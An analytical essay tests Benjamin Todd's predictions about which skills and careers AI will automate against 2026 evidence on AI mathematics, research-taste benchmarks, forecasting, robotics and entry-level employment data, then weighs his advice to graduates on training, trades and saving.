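Todd named conceptual insight and research taste, a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, among the hardest things to automate. His claim about insight is now out of date in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast general method exists. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*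 (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The proof contradicts Todd's prediction but fits his explanation of how AI learns. People can spend decades failing to find a proof, but a computer can check one, and OpenAI published a version of this proof for the proof checker Lean. Todd had grouped insight with messy work, but it belongs with coding when a machine can grade the result.

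Research taste is a closer test, because a good choice of experiment is harder to grade. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures it with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, and Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

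This makes Todd's claim out of date for one part of research taste, choosing experiments once somebody has set the question. In the book, Todd puts more weight on deciding which problems to give to AI in the first place, and the evidence suggests people are still better at that. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But performance is improving. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that in September the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

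Todd wrote in 2025 that AI might soon beat most people at some kinds of forecasting, and it has. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Wilson put the gap at 20 points in spring 2025. Todd's book still lists forecasting among the skills worth learning. It can still help a person make decisions, but anyone selling it as a service now has a strong and cheap competitor in AI. These questions also resolve within months, so the results are only weak evidence about judgement over years.

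### Robots and the work nobody has tested

Robots have begun to do useful factory work, in the kind of predictable setting where Todd expected them to succeed first. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate is still too low for long jobs, because a robot with a 96% chance of success at each of 20 steps would complete all of them only 44% of the time.

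The shortage of movement data also looks like a weaker barrier than it did, because general-purpose language models can now control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had several of them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither result shows a robot doing anything close to rewiring an old house, so Todd's case for complex physical skills stands for now.

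Nobody has tested whether AI can build a company over five years, start a cultural movement or run a political strategy. A trial would take as long as the work, and the model would be obsolete before the trial ended. Todd's claim that such work will last longest therefore rests on the argument about training.

### Todd's warning about faster progress

Todd warned in the 2025 article that a new kind of AI, or faster progress, could invalidate this part of the advice, because AI might then surpass most people even at messy, long-horizon work relatively soon. The acceleration may already have started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing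 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

Faster AI progress may not extend to messy work. If models improve twice as fast only on tasks a computer can grade, the gap between their performance on those tasks and on messy work will widen. But if the skill they gain on gradable tasks carries over to messy work, Todd's advice fails. The better ratings for evaluation design suggest that some of that skill does carry over.

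### A different argument for messy jobs

In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu respond to the claim that AI will end human work, and reach a conclusion like Todd's by another route. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, reports their view that being difficult does little to protect a job. Garicano points out that chess is so hard that people can study it all their lives and still play badly, yet it was among the first things computers mastered.

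The economists use "messy" for a job whose tasks are so closely linked that removing one makes the rest unworkable, whereas Todd uses it for a task that lacks clear instructions and measurable results. A truck driver's job is clean, because other people load the truck and plan the route. A bank manager who looks after small businesses has a messy job, because researching a client's finances feeds directly into the conversation with the client. Garicano's example in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) is the head of engineering at a factory, who hires staff, buys machines and decides where to put them, and negotiates the plans with workers and managers. Much of this depends on local knowledge that isn't in textbooks.

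This protection could outlast the one Todd describes, since better training wouldn't remove it. An employer would have to reorganise the job. But employers have a reason to do so. In a working paper that Owens describes, Garicano and his co-authors find that productivity rises most when firms break jobs apart. Wages can then fall, as displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks.

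## Job forecasts and career advice, compared with employment data

Todd writes more about skills than about particular jobs, and he calls his job forecasts speculation. In his 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, he guesses that entry-level positions will fare poorly in fields such as finance, technology, law and government, while a growing class of managers oversees AI agents. Entry-level pay could still rise in the short run. In jobs that need someone physically present, such as policing, teaching and surgery, he expects incomes to grow about as fast as the economy until robots can do the work.

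Within each organisation, a few people directing many agents would replace a larger number doing routine work. Todd calls this "pyramid replacement", a term he takes from the writer Luke Drago. As a precedent, his book cites Goldman Sachs's cash equities desk, which had 600 traders in 2000 and two in 2017, with 200 engineers supporting them. The desk lost two-thirds of its staff, but most of those who remained were engineers, not managers. Todd adds that new organisations will form as the economy grows, so total employment might hold up for a while even if each organisation needs fewer people.

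Todd's guesses about professions follow the same lines. Senior lawyers would use AI for research, review the key decisions and talk to clients, while AI took over more routine legal work. Healthcare workers would spend less time on diagnosis and paperwork and more on physical treatment, with steady but perhaps slower-growing wages. Consultancies might lose junior work to AI but gain clients who want advice about it, and might keep hiring juniors so they have senior staff later.

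In the May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Todd about a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. Todd replied that "something like 10% unemployment could be quite likely", partly because change will be so fast. He gave no date and added that technologists are often too quick to predict mass unemployment.

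### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists have tested similar claims without addressing Todd. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

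Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6%.

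Young workers' employment fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms laid off more. Base pay didn't show a similar change. The declines appear mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment shows no similar fall where people use Claude to assist their own work, as Todd's distinction between substitutes and complements would predict.

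Graduates may also be ending up in worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, so graduates' earnings can fall even if no employer cuts the pay for a given job.

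In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no matching rise in unemployment. They used a national household survey from June to August 2026 to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. However, a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment figures can understate the damage.

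### AI, interest rates or the end of a hiring boom

Todd warned in a footnote against blaming AI for the weak market in software jobs. Companies hired developers rapidly in the post-pandemic boom of 2022 and cut back as interest rates rose, and many other office jobs followed a similar but milder pattern. He concluded that the wider economy explained most of the slump, though managers might also have been hiring less because they expected better AI.

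The payroll data allow a partial test. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, using firms that ADP has tracked since 2018.

| Adjustment | Exposed jobs behind by | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | ±8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | ±9 |
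| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 points | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but don't account well for why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Education explains much more of it. If demand for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI competes with graduates because it can supply the knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of that effect. With all three adjustments, the margin of error includes zero.

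*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises another difficulty, the timing of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that exposed and unexposed jobs were diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. They reply that exposed jobs had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and later fell below it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

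The weakness in white-collar employment more broadly has the same mix of possible causes. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes alongside AI. But the end of a boom should return employment to its old trend, and would push it far below that trend only if firms overcorrected. White-collar job growth might also have slowed without AI.

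### Denmark and the whole economy

Denmark is a useful comparison because researchers can match employers to employees in its official records. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used such data and found that chatbots had minimal effects on earnings and hours, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025). Their 2026 study compares changes over time between affected and unaffected groups. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports the study's finding that AI adoption isn't the main cause of the decline in early-career employment in Denmark.

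Employment has nevertheless fallen below trend at some Danish firms that adopted AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its earlier employment trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further below trend than non-adopters. Adopters' employment was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in others, because the firms hired less. These firms employ too few people to affect national employment. Adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the jobs lost in exposed industries, which makes the finding compatible with Humlum and Vestergaard's.

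Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University look for disruption across the US economy by measuring how much the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release. They found broad stability after 33 months, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. In the October 2026 update, they still saw no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

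That method can easily miss what the payroll study finds. If an accountancy firm keeps its older accountants and stops hiring 23-year-olds, the mix of occupations hardly changes. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of employment, and 57% of them started out in the exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes less than 0.7% of all jobs. Jed Kolko of the Peterson Institute for International Economics reviewed the early research for the Hamilton Project and judged it inconclusive and a weak guide to the future.

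### Are organisations becoming top-heavy?

The evidence for fewer juniors is better than the evidence for more managers. In the payroll data, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in exposed occupations grew by about 10%, but these workers aren't necessarily managers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's findings are closer to the forecast. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports that they found junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors.

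Suppose a team has ten juniors and two managers, and five juniors leave without being replaced. Managers now make up 29% of the team instead of 17%, though there are still only two of them. For Todd's forecast to be right, the number of managers must grow too. In 2025 he wrote that management employment was growing rapidly, but it was already growing before AI agents could do much, so that growth isn't evidence of pyramid replacement.

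Software development is a natural test of Todd's forecast. US employment of developers rose from 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024, according to the 80,000 Hours book chapter. Todd describes signs that companies are hiring fewer of the most junior engineers, while senior employment and average pay have gone up. This matches his forecast, but average pay also rises when a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid staff, even if nobody gets a raise.

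### Unemployment and construction pay

Total US employment was still growing in autumn 2026. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government revised the gains for August and September upward by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

If unemployment starts at 4%, it has to rise by six points to reach Todd's 10%. Whether it does depends on how many people lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones. If AI displaced 6% of workers every year and each took six months to find another job, unemployment would rise by about three points, or by six if each took a year. Todd's forecast can therefore come true while average wages rise, provided that displaced workers are slow to move into the jobs where pay is rising. So far employers have adjusted by hiring less, which hurts people looking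 for a first job but puts few existing employees out of work.

Todd also expects data-centre construction to raise demand for some physical skills, but his evidence on pay is weak. In May he said that data-centre electricians in Virginia had already seen big pay increases. The 37% premium in the book compares a union rate of $59.50 an hour in Northern Virginia with a national average of $43.40. Without an earlier figure, this comparison can't show that pay rose. The union credits data centres with pushing up pay, but electricians in Northern Virginia may have earned more than the national average before the building boom.

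### What Todd advises

Todd's main advice is to learn to use AI on real problems, starting in one's current job. The skill should become more valuable as AI improves, and people can learn it without resigning or taking a course. He suggests that people who can change jobs consider a startup that applies AI to a practical problem, because they would also learn management and entrepreneurship there.

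Todd advises graduates to skip routine entry-level office jobs if they can, since AI is eroding the work that used to train people for leadership. He suggests they find a good mentor, join a small but growing organisation, or run a side project such as an online shop or a community event. Large companies tend to give newcomers narrower and more routine work. The Danish results complicate the advice to join a small organisation, because the whole employment gap among AI adopters came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. That advice therefore depends on finding a small firm that still needs more people as it grows.

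Todd is also wary of long training, including PhDs and medical school. If eight years of training cost $50,000 a year in fees and lost pay, and then raised a person's income by $100,000 a year, somebody who started in 2026 would break even in 2038. A one-year course that cost $50,000 and added $20,000 a year would break even around 2030. Todd thinks AGI by 2035 is more likely than not, barring a major pause, so in his view the longer course is much riskier.

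If AI progress plateaus for a long time, someone who avoided medical school would miss out on decades of a doctor's higher income. Doctors also control who may practise, which Todd lists as a protection against automation. He makes exceptions for people who can do useful work while they study, expect slower AI progress or lack other options. He still thinks most students should finish college.

Job prospects can change while someone is still training, as in mathematics. Todd wrote in 2025 that AI was already beyond PhD level at answering well-defined mathematical questions, and that the bar for true expertise would keep rising as AI improved. He advises people to pursue such expertise only if they can reach the forefront of a field fast enough and stay there. A student in the fifth year of a PhD in late 2026 chose the subject before ChatGPT existed. Todd notes in the book that academic employment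 could stay steady because it doesn't depend mainly on market forces. But a steady number of posts wouldn't help a student much if universities started hiring for different skills.

Finally, Todd recommends saving more, looking after one's mental health and continuing to move towards whatever AI can't yet do. Savings would make people less dependent on government redistribution if wages collapsed, and would pay for the gaps between jobs that frequent moves create.

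### Why not become a plumber?

Qureshi suggested to Todd that research and engineering might be automated before manual trades, so people who want a secure wage should perhaps become nurses or blue-collar workers. Todd replied that leaving these fields too early means missing the period when the remaining work is worth most. Software engineers now each direct several AI agents and say that reviewing the code has become the bottleneck. Someone who can review it well is more valuable than before and can later move to a job where people want a human.

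Todd also compared current pay. A student who could go into consulting would start on a much higher salary than a plumber, and the plumber's pay might take a long time to catch up. If the consultant's pay starts at $120,000 and falls by 5% a year, while the plumber's starts at $60,000 and rises by 5% a year, they would earn the same after about seven years. Todd would steer this student towards office work that relies on social skills, management or messy problems. He thinks the case for a trade has become stronger for someone already undecided between a trade and college.

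The pay comparison leaves out the chance of getting the job. In the payroll data, employers cut hiring but mostly kept base pay the same, so consulting can still pay twice as much as plumbing while hiring fewer graduates. When comparing the two salaries, Todd's student should also consider the odds of getting a consulting offer and what they would do without one.

### Who takes the gains, and how long is a career?

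Qureshi also asked why a small class of existing managers wouldn't capture the benefits and leave everybody else worse off. Todd accepted that top-heavy organisations would probably increase inequality in the short term. But he said 50–60% of people work in service, blue-collar and physical jobs, which mostly pay around or below the median wage, and that their pay could rise because AI will remain bad at those jobs the longest.

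In the longer run, Todd expects inequality to grow as owning chips and robots comes to matter more than working. He argues that ordinary people could still be far better off in a society 100 times richer, unless inequality grew hugely and there was no redistribution. But people with no investments or marketable skills would share in those gains only through redistribution. The advice to save is least useful to people on low pay, who face the greatest risk and have little to put aside.

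Another objection is that AGI may come too soon for career planning to be worthwhile. Qureshi mentioned a joke that the book should have been called *8,000 Hours*, which is about four years of full-time work. Todd answered that some people favour acting as if AGI will come very soon, because fewer people are prepared for that case. But he said a student may be unable to contribute much by 2029, while ten years' experience in government could make them 10 or 100 times more useful. He suggested that most people plan for somewhat longer than the shortest timeline, and that established workers give more weight to the next few years.

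This reasoning is about doing good and doesn't directly apply to earning a living. Preparing for the later scenario may be worthwhile for society even if the preparation probably comes too late, because the benefit would be so large if it came in time. But a worker with rent to pay may reasonably prefer training that pays off soon.

### If everybody follows the advice

The interview didn't cover what happens when many people follow the same advice. One graduate can get ahead by learning to direct AI agents, but if most graduates do so, employers will come to expect the skill and stop paying extra for it. Learning to direct AI is Todd's top recommendation, but it does poorly on his own test of whether a skill is hard for others to learn. The advice works best for people who act early or combine AI with knowledge that takes longer to acquire. Small growing firms also have a limited number of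 openings.

Employers face a similar problem. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. Suppose a profession has 100 managers, five retire each year, and one junior in four becomes a manager after ten years. The profession has to hire 20 juniors a year to replace the retirees. If firms hire only ten, they save money immediately and notice no shortage of managers for a decade. Each firm also has less reason to train its own managers because it can hope to hire those its competitors have trained.

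If AI agents can do managers' work within ten years, firms that cut junior hiring will have saved the cost of training people they no longer need. Otherwise, experienced managers will be scarce and expensive, and the few juniors hired during the cut will have done very well out of the entry-level jobs that Todd advises graduates to skip.
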